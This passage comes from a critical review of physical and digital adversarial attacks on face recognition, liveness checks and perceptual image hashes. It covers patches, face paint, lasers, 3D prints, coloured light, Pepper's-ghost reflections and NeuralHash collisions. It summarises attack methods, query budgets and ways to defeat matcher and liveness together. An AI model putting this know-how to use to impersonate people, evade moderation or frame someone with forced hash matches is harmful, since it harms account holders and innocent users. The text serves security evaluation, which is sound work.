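The other method is to send the system pictures and refine the pattern according to the scores it returns, as Sharif and colleagues did with Face++. Testing every value separately would be slow, because a colour picture of 112 by 112 pixels contains 37,632 numbers. Attackers therefore search among simpler patterns.

To design a forehead patch, for example, Kaznacheev and colleagues used a program that starts with a blank patch, tries a batch of random blurred spots, keeps the one that most reduces the wearer's similarity to their own photo, and repeats. The left half mirrors the right, which reduces the number of possibilities. The search needed about 10,000 queries to produce an effective patch. Forcing the patch to be grey and symmetrical also improved the results. In digital tests on ArcFace, the success rate fell from 80.7% to 70.1% when the researchers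 allowed colour and to 65.4% when they dropped the symmetry.

How long 10,000 queries take depends on where the attacker sends them. Kaznacheev and colleagues list Microsoft's face recognition service as allowing 20 requests a minute on its free plan and 10 a second by default on its paid plans, so the search would take a little over eight hours on the free plan or about 17 minutes on a paid one. Limits like these are only a nuisance to the attacker, but a limit on failed logins could make the search impractical. Google's cap on selfies for unlocking certain features would allow 26 tries a year, and at that rate the same search would take more than 380 years.

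Hiding the score, as Face Check did, removes the feedback that guides such a search. Some attacks need only yes-or-no answers. They start from a picture that the system accepts and change it step by step while it still passes. But at a login, an attacker who already has a picture that passes has no need to change it.

None of this stops transfer, because the attacker crafts the pattern on other models and may need only one login attempt. If two patterns each had an independent 20% chance of passing, an attacker with two tries would get in 36% of the time. Attempt limits therefore protect well against searching through repeated logins, but much less well against a pattern that works the first time. The strictness of the threshold and the private model's similarity to the open ones matter more for such patterns.

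### Patches, screens and paint that prevent recognition

Several recent physical tests concern dodging. Kaznacheev and colleagues printed their forehead patch and filmed ten people for 60 seconds each, indoors and in daylight, as they walked towards the camera and moved their heads by up to 15 degrees. (Their limitations section mentions only indoor conditions, but their results include both.) The software looked for the wearer among thousands of other faces. ArcFace, which the researchers had used to design the patch, misidentified the wearer in 63% to 72% of frames, while FaceNet, which they hadn't used, did so in 92% to 99%.

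The patch may have worked better on the unseen model, FaceNet, because FaceNet copes badly with an unfamiliar forehead. In the digital tests, FaceNet failed to match 68.2% of the photos when the researchers covered the forehead with a piece of someone else's, compared with 86.4% for the crafted patch. For ArcFace, the figures were 5.7% and 80.7%. Much of the apparent transfer to FaceNet may therefore have nothing to do with the crafted pattern. The physical results don't include a plain patch or a borrowed forehead for comparison.

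Leonenkova and colleagues tested a commercial camera with an attack they call DiPA, in which the attacker holds a phone displaying the pattern near the mouth. Using a phone avoids printing and lets the attacker change the pattern immediately. The researchers considered it infeasible to optimise the pattern on the camera itself, which exposes no gradients and strictly limits queries, so they optimised it on the three open models and relied on it transferring to the camera.

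Five volunteers each tried five patterns five times, for 125 trials per version of the attack. The camera failed to identify the volunteer in 48% of trials with the basic version and 56% with a version that smoothed the pattern. That difference is small enough to be chance, and the researchers had expected smoothing to matter less on a screen than on paper. Three older attacks, shown on the same phone, succeeded in 24% to 28% of trials. The camera still recognised people who held up a black, white or randomly patterned screen, so the crafted patterns seem to have caused the failures. This is decent evidence that the attack can transfer to a commercial camera, but with only five people it's hard to estimate how often it works.

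In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with face paint. To find a pattern that would hide anyone from surveillance, they optimised simple stripes and chevrons that a person can paint on in five to ten minutes. They photographed 20 people in five poses and at two distances, then ran ten open models on the 1,120 photos.

Without paint, the models were 99.5% accurate on average at recognising photos of the same person. A random pattern lowered this to 94.9%, the best optimised stripes to 82.8% and the best chevrons to 80.2%. The results varied widely between models. With the chevrons, one version of FaceNet was right only 48.7% of the time, while several newer or larger models stayed above 94%.

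The researchers also used an image generator to add the same patterns to photos. In those images, the chevrons cut average accuracy to 26.2%, so the simulation greatly exaggerated the paint's effect. Small painting errors don't seem to explain the gap, since slight changes to a pattern's colours, widths and angles rarely mattered much in the digital tests. Borsukiewicz and colleagues attribute the gap partly to conditions that made recognition easier, as the photos were sharp, the lighting was steady and everyone was photographed on a single day. The paint did lower the similarity scores, but often not enough for them to fall below the threshold.

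The researchers tuned that threshold on the day to the people in the test, which favoured recognition. A stricter threshold would have made dodging easier. Several participants said they couldn't unlock their phones with Face ID while wearing the paint, and the researchers suspect a strict threshold was the reason. If so, that threshold would also have protected those phones against impersonators.

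### Attempts to pass as a chosen person

The largest set of impersonation trials is purely digital. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition at IJCB, a biometrics conference, in which teams built face matchers meant to withstand adversarial examples. The organisers made the examples on ArcFace and tested how well they transferred to other matchers. The test included 220,000 impersonation attempts and 44,000 dodging attempts.

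The winning matcher accepted 6.1% of the impersonations made with one method and 19.8% of those made with another. The organisers' dodging attempts with the same two methods succeeded 14.0% and 40.6% of the time. Impersonation was also harder than dodging against most of the other entries. The winner blurred every picture before comparing it, a crude defence that an out-of-focus camera might partly reproduce.

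These matchers were far too inaccurate for a login. Even without an attack, the winner had an equal error rate of 4.1%, and the weakest entry 39.2%. If the organisers counted successes at about the equal-error threshold, the winner would have accepted about 4% of ordinary strangers, and the less effective attack added only about two percentage points. The results support the claim that impersonation transfers less readily than dodging, but the percentages are a poor guide to how often these attacks would succeed against a bank.

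Wang, Liu and colleagues tried impersonation against a real camera, using an infrared laser. In their attack, called AGILE, a small laser in a pair of glasses shines into the camera's lens and adds rings and a blur to the picture. People can't see the light, and the attacker can adjust its strength during the attack, which is impossible with a printed pattern.

Impersonation hardly ever worked when the researchers tried one strength after another. Fifteen attackers tried to pass as each of five randomly chosen people at 190 settings, or 2,850 combinations per target. They succeeded 0, 22, 17, 6 and 0 times, or 0.3% overall. (The paper gives 2.1% for the fourth target, but six out of 2,850 is 0.2%.) No attacker could pass as the first or last target, apparently because their faces were too different for the laser to compensate. Dodging succeeded at about 9% of settings in a test with five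 attackers.

Impersonating someone was much easier when it didn't matter whom. With a database of 1,000 users, each of the 15 attackers passed as at least one of them. That would matter at a door that opens for any employee, but not at a login to a specific account.

The researchers got better results when they first simulated the laser's effect on the matcher by computer, then chose the settings and the pairs of attackers and targets most likely to succeed. They report, for example, an 80% success rate within eight seconds, and say the attack was also effective in tests against commercial models. In the planned attack, however, the attacker knows the face database, the model and the camera. Choosing the best attacker from a group of 15 is also a considerable advantage that a thief working alone doesn't have.

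### 3D prints and phones

The strongest published evidence for impersonation comes from physical tests by Yang and colleagues. They photographed volunteers, designed a 3D-printed face patch for each of 50 pairs of attackers and victims, and stuck it on the attacker. They tested the patches on two popular phones and two access control systems, whose makers they did not name. All four had defences against false faces as well as a face matcher.

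On one device, 23 of the 50 pairs passed. The other three devices took more work to set up, so the researchers tested ten randomly chosen pairs on each, and six, seven and three passed. Because these samples are small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65% for the device where three of ten passed, and from 32% to 61% for the one where 23 of 50 passed. Even 7% would be alarming for a product that protects people's accounts, since an ordinary stranger should almost never pass.

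Yang and colleagues also submitted photos of the wearers to three commercial face matching services. The average similarity to the victim rose from 8.5–24.1 out of 100 to 74.9–84.2. These averages don't show how many pairs would have passed, which also depends on the threshold used.

The main results compare the printed piece only with the attacker's bare face, not with an unaltered copy of the victim's eyes and nose. The search worked best when it started from the victim's features, so that second comparison would help separate the effect of the optimisation from that of an ordinary partial mask. The main results also count successful pairs without recording how many tries each took, so they don't show how many successes a limit on attempts would have prevented.

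The Chinese company RealAI reported even more success in an earlier test with a much simpler method. According to Kang (2021), in *Special glasses make face recognition of 19 Android phones useless*, the company printed a pattern from a photo of the phone's owner, stuck it to a pair of glasses and opened 19 of 20 phones within 15 minutes. The 19 were Android phones from the five leading Chinese brands, ranging from cheap models to a flagship released the month before. The twentieth, an iPhone 11, did not open. RealAI also said it had fooled government and financial apps and opened a bank account in the owner's name.

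If that is accurate, the attack transferred through the camera on almost every Android phone RealAI tried. But the report doesn't give the number of attempts, the number of people or the thresholds. It also doesn't mention a control, such as the same glasses with a plain cut-out of the owner's eyes. Phones differ in their sensors as well as their face matchers, so the iPhone's resistance doesn't show which part of the phone stopped the attack.

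RealAI and the 3D study aren't fully independent of each other either. RealAI grew out of Tsinghua University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and several people who worked on the 3D study had ties to both. These ties make replication by an outside group more valuable, though they are no reason to dismiss the results.

A single unlock is also less informative than a success rate. The security company IOActive (2025) tested face unlock on commercial phones with an ordinary single-lens selfie camera. Once its testers get a phone to open, they calculate how often it accepts the false face, using Android's spoof acceptance rate. Similar figures for crafted glasses would make RealAI's claim much easier to assess.

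### Comparing the tests

The table sets out the main results. The goals and the ways of counting differ, so the percentages don't form a ranking.

| Test | Goal | Target | People | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead patch, Kaznacheev and colleagues | Dodging | Two open models | 10 | Search for the most similar face | 63% to 72% of frames on the design model, 92% to 99% on the other |
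| Phone screen (DiPA), Leonenkova and colleagues | Dodging | Commercial camera | 5 | The camera's own | 48% of trials, or 56% with smoothing |
| Face paint, Borsukiewicz and colleagues | Dodging | Ten open models | 20 | Tuned on the day | Accuracy fell from 99.5% to 80.2% |
| Laser without planning (AGILE), Wang and colleagues | Dodging | Open model | 5 | Preset for the model | About 9% of settings |
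| Laser without planning (AGILE), Wang and colleagues | Impersonation | Open model | 15 attackers, 5 targets | Preset for the model | 0.3% of combinations |
| IJCB 2025, Tremoço and colleagues | Impersonation, digital only | Four competition entries | 220,000 attempts | Not stated | 6% to 47%, depending on method and entry |
| 3D print, Yang and colleagues | Impersonation | Two phones, two access control systems | 50 pairs on one device, 10 on each of the others | The devices' own | 46%, 60%, 70% and 30% of pairs |
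| Printed glasses (RealAI), Kang | Impersonation | 20 phones | Not stated | The phones' own | 19 phones opened |

Four of the eight rows concern dodging, and five involve only open models or models built for a competition. Only two describe impersonating a chosen person through a camera on commercial products, and these are the only two connected to RealAI.

None of the tests has a reported false match rate of one in 10,000 or lower, as NIST now requires. The commercial products presumably used settings suited to their purpose, but without knowing their false match rates, nobody can tell whether the phones and door locks tested were as strict as a bank's selfie check.

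These tests emphasize dodging more than the field as a whole does. Of the 40 physical attacks that the survey by Wang and colleagues classifies, 30 aim at impersonation, and 16 of those don't require access to the model. Researchers have physically tested far fewer attacks on commercial systems. Yang and colleagues compared eight physical attacks, including their own, and listed only three that had been tried on commercial face recognition, in 10, 3 and 50 physical tests. Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, likewise found that the many published attacks hadn't made the real threat any easier to judge.

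On this evidence, an attacker can fool some commercial face checks with a crafted object, without access to the model. But the best results come from objects that closely imitate part of the victim's face. The evidence that an arbitrary-looking pattern can do the same is much weaker and comes largely from the report about RealAI's glasses.

### The missing experiment

An impersonation trial on current commercial systems would settle the matter if it kept the operator's normal threshold and limit on attempts. The researchers would need volunteers who agree to enrol as victims, and they should pair attackers with victims in advance. Sharif and colleagues instead tried new targets after a failure in their 2019 study.

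Each attacker should try with a bare face, with an unaltered print of the relevant part of the victim's face, and with the crafted version. The researchers should report how many attacker-victim pairs pass on the first try and how many pass within the attempt limit, along with the system's false match rate. They should also count attackers' practice attempts on other copies of the product, because a limit on the victim's account wouldn't restrict those.

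If none of 300 independent attacker-victim pairs passed in such a trial, the true success rate would very probably be below 1%. Pairs that share an attacker or a victim aren't independent, so the trial would need a few hundred of each. If the crafted version did clearly better than the plain print, face matchers would have a weakness that better mask detection might not fix. If the two did equally well, the money would be better spent on detecting masks.

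## Whether the same input also passes the liveness check

Most of the attacks described so far, including the printed spectacles, the forehead patch and the face paint, only had to fool a face matcher. A selfie login also runs a liveness check, which is meant to detect masks, so a pattern that always fools the matcher is useless to an intruder if it also makes the face look like a mask.

### How liveness checks work

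A passive check needs only an ordinary selfie or a short video. A neural network looks for signs of a false face, such as the texture of paper, the interference pattern of a photographed screen, or eyes that never blink. Some networks also estimate depth from a single colour picture. As Cao and colleagues describe, developers train them to tell a flat face from a solid one by labelling prints and screens as having no facial depth.

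Other checks prompt the user to turn their head, blink or read out digits. A printed photo can't pass these checks, and a recorded video passes only if the attacker guessed the prompts. A face swap can copy whatever movement the attacker makes, and prompts added little protection in Li and colleagues' tests of commercial services.

A check can also flash a random series of colours on the phone's screen and look for the same series reflected from the face. Six flashes drawn from four colours allow 4⁶ = 4,096 series, so an old video will almost never show the right one. The reflection also depends on the shape of the face, because light weakens with distance. If the screen were a single point, 30 cm from the tip of the nose and 33 cm from the cheeks, the nose would receive (33/30)² = 1.21 times as much light as the cheeks do. A flat print would brighten more evenly.

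Depth cameras measure the shape directly. In the structured-light type, a projector casts infrared dots onto the face, and a camera beside it records where they land. The position of each dot shifts sideways by an amount that depends on distance:

shift = focal length × gap between projector and camera / distance

With a focal length of 500 pixels and a gap of 2.5 cm, a dot on a nose 37 cm away shifts by 33.8 pixels, and a dot on a cheek 40 cm away shifts by 31.3. On a photo held squarely at 40 cm, every dot shifts by 31.3 pixels.

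An infrared camera helps even without the dots. Ordinary screens emit very little infrared light, so a face on a phone display comes out almost black.

A service that has to work on nearly any phone or laptop can usually count only on a colour camera and a screen, so the weaknesses of passive checks matter more to it than to a phone maker that builds a depth sensor into its phones.

### Two tests for one picture

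The system accepts a picture x only if

similarity(x, enrolment image) ≥ match threshold, and liveness(x) ≥ liveness threshold

An attacker can start with a photo of the victim, which already satisfies the matcher, and make it look alive, or start with their own live face and make it look like the victim's. Either way, a change that helps with one test can hurt with the other. For example, a printed patch around the eyes may increase the similarity to the victim, but it also looks like paper, which can make the liveness check fail.

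Passing the matcher is almost no evidence that an input will also pass the liveness check. In *Device-aware Optical Adversarial Attack for a Portable Projector-camera System*, for example, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) projected crafted patterns onto five people and onto five false heads and masks made of plastic, plaster, resin and silicone. Nearly all passed as the chosen target on three open matchers, although the thresholds were lenient and only the best of three photos counted. In the greyscale tests, the false heads and masks had an average similarity of 0.58 to the target, slightly higher than the people's 0.56. The experiment didn't include a liveness check, which ought to reject a plaster head however well it matches.

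### Printed faces under coloured light

In Cao and colleagues' AdvColor attack, the attacker shows the camera a printed photo of the victim under a coloured lamp. The lamp and a tripod cost less than $38 in total.

The attacker only has to choose three numbers, the strengths of red, green and blue. A program tries colours on a digital copy of the photo, with simulated changes in angle, brightness and blur, and looks for the colour that minimises

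share of versions rejected as fake + λ × average loss of face quality in the versions accepted as live

Before matching, the system checks face quality, a score for how usable a picture is. The constant λ sets how much weight this score has in the search.

The two tests can conflict, as the effect of λ shows. In a simulation with 50 pictures, the search fooled the liveness model every time whether λ was 0 or 0.6, but its success rate against the whole system was 29% at 0 and 94% at 0.6. The conflict was easy to resolve because changing the colour leaves the victim's features in place.

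The researchers then photographed real prints with an iPhone. Only 7% of the prints fooled the liveness model in ordinary light, compared with 96% under the coloured lamp in the best arrangement. Cao and colleagues report an overall success rate of 88% against the whole system, but they define it as the share of correct matches among pictures that had already passed the liveness and quality tests, so its meaning is unclear. On that definition, at most 0.96 × 0.88 = 84% of the prints passed the whole system.

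These results also depended on a search that used an average of about 24,000 yes-or-no answers per picture from the liveness model under attack, far more than a login that caps attempts would give. An attacker could find a colour using another model and reuse it, but in a simulation, two such colours fooled a different liveness model only 31.6% and 10.5% of the time.

Cao and colleagues also tested two commercial liveness products with 500 photos taken under light of randomly chosen colours. One product accepted 10.6% and the other 3.2%. Pictures sometimes had to include the area around the face, which exposed the edge of the paper, and one product often rejected pictures with coloured light before they reached the liveness model. The researchers hadn't tailored the colours to these products, and an attacker who did might succeed more often. But they gave no acceptance rate for plain prints,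 so it isn't clear that the coloured light helped.

Retraining the liveness model on coloured pictures reduced the attack's simulated success rate against the whole system from 94% to 77%. It also made the model less accurate on ordinary pictures, so it would reject more customers or accept more fakes at login.

### A survey of industry workers

Cao and colleagues surveyed 40 people who work in industry to find out whether attackers gain much from making their changes invisible. Of these, 78% thought visible attacks were more harmful than imperceptible ones, and 98% thought they were easier to carry out. Half said customers had already reported problems with visible attacks. The researchers concluded that visible but accessible attacks threaten commercial systems more than imperceptible ones.

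That conclusion is probably right for logins, where nobody watches the attacker, but the survey adds little support for it. The researchers recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and told them how well each attack performed, including AdvColor, which the participants then judged the most threatening. Their answers are also opinions about risk, not counts of incidents. More than half of the participants, including all the managers, also warned against underestimating imperceptible attacks.

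### Altering one picture to fool both models

An attacker who starts with a picture of someone other than the target has to fool both the face matcher and the liveness check with the same image. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried this digitally on 1,000 pairs of different people in *Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models*. For each pair, they slightly altered a photo of a print or screen showing one person so that the matcher would match it to the other person and the liveness model would classify it as live.

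The researchers compared their method with eight earlier attacks that target only the matcher. The ranges below cover three matchers that they had not used to build the pictures. IADG and AMEL are liveness models.

| | Eight matcher-only attacks | Joint attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the matcher | 20.9% to 43.8% | 55.7% to 61.3% |
| Fools IADG | 2.1% to 5.3% | 94.4% |
| Fools AMEL | 1.5% to 3.0% | 41.0% |
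| Fools the matcher and IADG | 0.5% to 1.5% | 53.2% to 58.7% |
| Fools the matcher and AMEL | 0.5% to 1.2% | 26.8% to 29.1% |

The obvious attack on both models, following the sum of their gradients, can fail when one gradient is much larger than the other. In an invented example, brightening pixel A raises the match score by 4 and lowers the liveness score by 1, while brightening pixel B raises both by 1. The summed gradient is 3 for A and 2 for B. A step in those proportions raises the match score by 4 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 14 but lowers the liveness score by 1 × 3 − 1 × 2 = 1. If the attacker first divides the matcher's gradient by 4, the sum is 0 for A and 1.25 for B, and a step in those proportions raises both scores by 1.25.

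Zhou and colleagues adjust this balance at every step, according to the progress toward each goal. On AMEL, balancing raised the joint success rate from about 14% to between 27% and 29%. In an earlier paper with the same title, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024) treated the problem as a conflict between the directions of the two gradients, and looked for alterations around which they aligned.

The remaining gains came from making the pictures transfer better to other models. For the matcher, the method makes the picture resemble the victim's at several layers of the network, not only in the final embedding. For the liveness model, it moves the picture towards live faces in general, because copying one live photo would tie the result too closely to the model used in the search. Matchers trained to resist adversarial examples did no better, and the attack fooled them 63% to 74% of the time.

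The figures for AMEL are probably the better guide to a system the attacker has not seen. In a separate test, the researchers built their pictures using IADG and tried them on AMEL. If they did the same here, they had full access to IADG, which would explain the 94.4%.

Every picture in the test of the older attacks began as a photo of a print or screen, which a liveness model should reject even without a pattern. The comparison doesn't include the unaltered pictures, so the roughly 1% success rate can't show how much the patterns made for the matcher increased the chance of rejection. An attacker wearing a pattern on a live face would have an advantage, because the camera wouldn't be photographing a print or screen.

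An attacker who can inject a digital image wouldn't need to make one person's face match another's, because they could start with a photo of the victim and focus on fooling the liveness model.

### Light projected onto a live face

Projected light suits an attacker who starts with their own face. In *ProjAttacker*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that masks often fail liveness checks because they cover part of the face. Projected light leaves the face uncovered, so the camera still records real skin, movement and blinking. An earlier paper, *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2020), reported preliminary tests of the idea on 50 people with two open matchers and a commercial one.

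Skin changes the colours that fall on it, so Liu and colleagues calculate the result before projecting anything. For each colour the camera records,

recorded value = sum over wavelengths of (projector light + daylight) × skin reflectance × colour sensitivity

*Supplementary Material for ProjAttacker* (2025) describes this calculation and a neural network that simulates how a camera processes images. The calculation uses reflectance measured from Asian skin, so it may be less accurate for other people.

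The formula also shows that the projector can only add light, which limits the method. If daylight alone gives a patch of skin a brightness of 0.5 and the projector can add up to 0.3, the attacker can only choose values from 0.5 to 0.8. In stronger daylight, the projector contributes a smaller share of the picture's brightness.

The argument that the same input also passes the liveness check is most convincing for passive checks and depth cameras, because the attacker's face is alive and solid. Checks that prompt the user to move could be harder to pass, because the pattern stays where the projector aims it and slides across the face when the attacker turns their head. An infrared camera might barely record the pattern, since an ordinary projector emits mostly visible light.

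The supplement reports 50 physical tests in which alignment caused no significant problem. In a user study, 30 people compared the attack with two others for stealth, practicality and appearance. Jiang and colleagues also sent photos of their projected faces to three commercial matching services, which returned average confidence scores of about 70%, 81% and 46%. None of these tests measured how often the projected face passes a liveness check.

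### The Ghost Attack

Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, adapted a 19th-century stage trick called Pepper's ghost, in which a sheet of glass reflects a hidden actor so that a transparent figure seems to stand on the stage. In their version, the glass stands between the attacker and the camera and reflects the victim's face from a tablet. The camera records a mixture:

recorded picture = (1 − R) × attacker + R × victim

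R is the share of light that the glass reflects, about 9% in the experiment. If the tablet is as bright as the attacker's face, the victim's face contributes only 9% of the light. At the strongest setting, the tablet was ten times as bright, so the two faces contributed about equally (0.9 and 0.91). The attack needs no access to the matcher and no optimisation, so it is closer to a blended photo than to the crafted patterns above.

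According to Fitzsimmons and Czajka, the attack defeats face matchers, liveness checks and detectors of blended faces at the same time. They filmed 100 pairs of faces at different strengths of reflection and tested five matchers on 8,482 frames. ArcFace accepted 32.75% of the frames as someone other than the attacker. The table lists frames that matched the intended victim separately from the total.

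| Matcher | Accepted at 5% FMR | As the victim | Accepted at 1% FMR | As the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 32.75% | 6.73% | 13.67% | 0% |
| VGG-Face | 26.70% | 6.07% | 2.84% | 2.84% |
| buffalo_l | 9.30% | 9.30% | 7.26% | 7.26% |
| AdaFace | 8.35% | 8.35% | 5.52% | 5.52% |
| MagFace | 0.55% | 0.47% | 0.04% | 0% |

In most of its errors, ArcFace matched the mixture to someone other than the attacker or the victim, which doesn't open the victim's account. Only 6.73% of frames matched the victim at a threshold meant to accept 5% of ordinary strangers, and none did at the stricter threshold.

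The results for buffalo_l are more worrying, although its total is much lower. It accepted 7.26% of frames at an FMR of 1%, and all the accepted frames matched the victim. An attacker who needed only one accepted frame would have succeeded with 27 of the 100 videos. The 7.26% is an average that includes frames with weak reflections, so the strongest setting probably did better. However, an FMR of 1% is 100 times what NIST now allows. MagFace resisted the attack almost completely, but it rejected 14.81% of genuine pictures.

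The liveness results need a different correction. Fitzsimmons and Czajka set three liveness models to reject few genuine faces, then measured how many frames each model accepted as live:

| Liveness model | No reflection | Strongest reflection |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 94.25% | 94.50% |
| DeepPixBiS | 89.75% | 79.50% |
| DeepFace | 95.00% | 89.25% |

The experiment used pictures of the attackers' faces on a laptop screen instead of live people, and a working liveness check should reject such pictures. The models accepted 90% to 95% of them before the researchers added any reflection. The reflection made almost no difference to one model and made the other two more likely to reject the pictures, so the high acceptance rates are mainly evidence that these models can't recognise a laptop screen. An attacker could display the victim's face on the laptop and leave out the glass.

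Fitzsimmons and Czajka used screens to make the experiment easier to repeat, and concluded that using live people would not have changed the main findings. This is hard to accept for the liveness results, because a real face would give the models skin and depth. That might help the attacker, but a flat reflection might also stand out more against a real face. The separate rates also don't show what share of frames passed both tests. For buffalo_l at the stricter threshold, that share can't exceed 7.26%, the proportion that passed the matcher.

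### Sensors still to test

The physical tests of AdvColor, the Ghost Attack and Jiang's projector all relied on ordinary colour pictures. None involved infrared cameras, structured-light depth cameras, prompted movement or changing screen light. Fitzsimmons and Czajka suggest that an attacker could adjust the reflected face to follow prompts, but didn't try it. The best evidence that one object can pass both face recognition and the liveness check still comes from Yang and colleagues, whose 3D-printed patches got past phones and access control systems with defences against false faces.

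Better sensors would probably affect the attacks differently. A depth camera should expose AdvColor's flat print, but it might help the Ghost Attack, because most of its infrared dots would pass through the glass and reach the attacker's real face. The depth camera would then measure a three-dimensional face, while the other camera recorded a mixture of two people. A matcher that used infrared images would be harder to fool this way, since those images would probably show the attacker without the tablet's reflection.

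Depth hardware doesn't guarantee a reliable liveness check either. *DepthFake* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues) reports an attack that uses a flat photo against face authentication with structured-light cameras.

An impersonation trial with live attackers on commercial systems, with a bare face and a plain print for comparison, would also settle this question if researchers recorded the liveness and match results separately for each attempt. If bare faces passed the liveness check 98% of the time and faces with a crafted pattern passed 60% of the time, the pattern would be causing more than a third of attempts to fail the check. If plain prints passed 90% of the time, the check would be too weak for researchers to learn much from whether crafted prints passed.

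The same attackers should then repeat the trial on the same device with its depth or infrared sensor switched off, to show how much of the protection comes from the sensor.

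## Images used to label people and content

A liveness check makes sense only when a picture is supposed to come from a camera. Users of a photo-sharing site upload files, and editing them first is normal. Someone who wants to fool the site's recognition software can therefore change the pixels directly, and the change doesn't have to survive a printer, a lens or bad lighting.

Recognition on such a site doesn't let anyone in, but produces labels that serve as tagging signals.

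### How a label leads to action

Photo library software suggests names for faces, typically by comparing embeddings much as a login check does. Moderation software labels uploads with categories such as sexual or violent. Platforms also compare uploads with lists of known images, such as copyrighted photos or pictures of child sexual abuse, and some look for profile pictures copied from another account.

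The consequences of these labels vary widely. A wrong name in a private album is usually a nuisance, although joke tags could make Facebook's friend-recognition test harder to pass. A match with a list of known abuse images can lead to an account closure and a criminal investigation.

If software that looks for copied profile pictures misses one, an impostor can go on asking the victim's friends for money. If it labels the victim's account as the copy, the victim loses the account and the impostor keeps the fake one. This can happen even when the software matches the pictures correctly, because a match doesn't show who copied whom.

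An attacker can try to cause either error by altering a listed picture so that it no longer matches (evasion) or a harmless picture so that it does (a forced collision). Evasion resembles dodging at a face check, and a forced collision resembles impersonation.

Engineers at the security start-up ZeroFOX came across a fake celebrity profile whose photo had tiny white dots across the face, according to a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Business Standard. The engineers suspected that the dots were meant to trick a filter for celebrity impersonators, but they weren't certain.

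### Comparing pictures by their hashes

An exact comparison of files would fail as soon as someone resized a listed picture. Platforms therefore use a perceptual hash, a short code that comes out the same or nearly the same for pictures that look alike. In a simple version, the software shrinks the picture to a few blocks and writes 1 for each block brighter than the average and 0 for each darker one. Suppose a picture shrinks to eight blocks with these brightness values:

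200, 180, 60, 40, 190, 120, 50, 30

The average is 108.75, so the hash is 11001100. Brightening every block by 20 raises the average by 20 as well and leaves the hash unchanged. If an edit darkens only the sixth block, from 120 to 100, the average falls to 106.25 and the hash becomes 11001000. The software then calculates

distance = number of bits that differ / length of the hash

which is 1/8, or 0.125. If the platform treats any distance up to 0.2 as a match, it still recognises the edited picture. An attacker would have to flip a second bit to escape. In this tiny example, that takes a large change, but real hashes have dozens of bits or more, and several usually lie close enough to the line to flip easily.

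As with a match threshold, a looser limit catches more edited copies but also more unrelated pictures. In *It's Not What It Looks Like*, Hao, Luo and colleagues (2021) found that security researchers mostly use limits between 0.1 and 0.4.

### Hiding pictures from search engines

Hao and colleagues attacked pHash, a common 64-bit image hash, by making small changes to pictures, optimised to increase the distance between the new hash and the original. They could compute the hash of any picture but used no knowledge of how pHash works. They searched a database of about 1.28 million pictures with a distance limit of 0.2, at which two pictures match if their hashes differ in at most 12 bits. The search still found every original when the attack aimed to flip ten bits, but when the attack aimed to flip 20, the search missed the originals of all 50 ordinary photos and 47 of 50 faces.

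The researchers then tried altered photos of 50 faces on four reverse image search engines, which people use to check where a profile picture or news photo came from. They couldn't query the engines' hashes, so they relied on attacks against pHash transferring to the engines. The table shows how often a true match appeared among the first ten results and what share of the results they checked was irrelevant.

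| Search engine | True match, original photo | True match, altered photo | Irrelevant results, original photo | Irrelevant results, altered photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinEye | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Google | 96% | 36% | 11% | 66% |
| Bing | 34% | 0% | 66% | 100% |
| Yandex | 86% | 58% | 21% | 90% |

The researchers report a 100% success rate on Bing, but Bing had found a match for only about a third of the unaltered photos, so the TinEye result is much stronger evidence. The researchers also stretched each picture's width by 24% and cropped it back to size. They compared the results with those for the untouched originals, which doesn't show how much of the effect came from stretching alone.

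A separate case study used a misleading 2020 picture of a Pennsylvania election worker. Google returned 160 matches for the original, including a newspaper's correction. It returned 11 for one altered version and none for a more strongly altered one.

Using several hashes didn't stop an attacker who knew about all of them. The researchers built a database that searched with five hashes and merged the results. When they optimised pictures against all five at once, the search didn't return any of the originals.

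### Apple's plan for iCloud

In 2021, Apple proposed checking users' photos for known images of child sexual abuse during upload to iCloud. Its hash, NeuralHash, uses a neural network to turn a picture into 128 numbers, then records which side of each of 96 planes the result falls on, much as ai.lock does with photos of objects. The user's device would start the comparison using an encrypted list, and Apple would learn the result only if an account had enough matches.

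Apple (2021) set out the safeguards in a threat-model document, which MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) covered on 13 August. In a test on 100 million photographs that didn't show abuse, NeuralHash produced three false matches. Apple cautiously assumed a rate of one in a million instead, and planned to act only after about 30 matches. If an account has λ false matches on average, and λ is small, the chance of at least 30 is roughly

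e^(−λ) × λ³⁰ / 30!

At the assumed rate, a library of a million photos would have one false match on average, so λ is 1 and the chance of wrongly flagging the account is less than one in 10³². Apple promised only that this chance would be less than one in a trillion for a given account. The formula assumes that false matches occur independently, but someone who can craft one false match can craft 30.

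Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, showed that it was feasible to alter a picture so that its hash matched that of an unrelated one. They extracted NeuralHash from a Mac, which gave them full access to the network, and used 20,580 photos of dogs as a stand-in for Apple's secret list. They then tried to give each of 10,000 other pictures exactly the same hash as one of the dog photos, and succeeded with about 91%. Many of the altered pictures had patches of colour, which were sometimes conspicuous.

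Evasion was far easier than producing a collision. The attack changed the hash of every picture in about five steps on average, compared with about 1,190 for a collision. Flipping a single bit counted as success in this test, which may not be enough if the system accepts near matches. However, the attack also succeeded every time when the researchers required it to flip more than half of the bits, and the pictures still looked much the same. Someone without the skills to run this attack could mirror the picture, which changed 29% of the bits on average, and the recipient could then mirror it back.

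### What it would take to frame someone

To get an innocent person reported, an attacker would first need a hash from Apple's list. The list was secret, but the blog Educated Guesswork pointed out that anyone who knew a picture on it could compute that picture's hash. The attacker would then have to get about 30 pictures crafted to collide with listed hashes into the victim's iCloud library.

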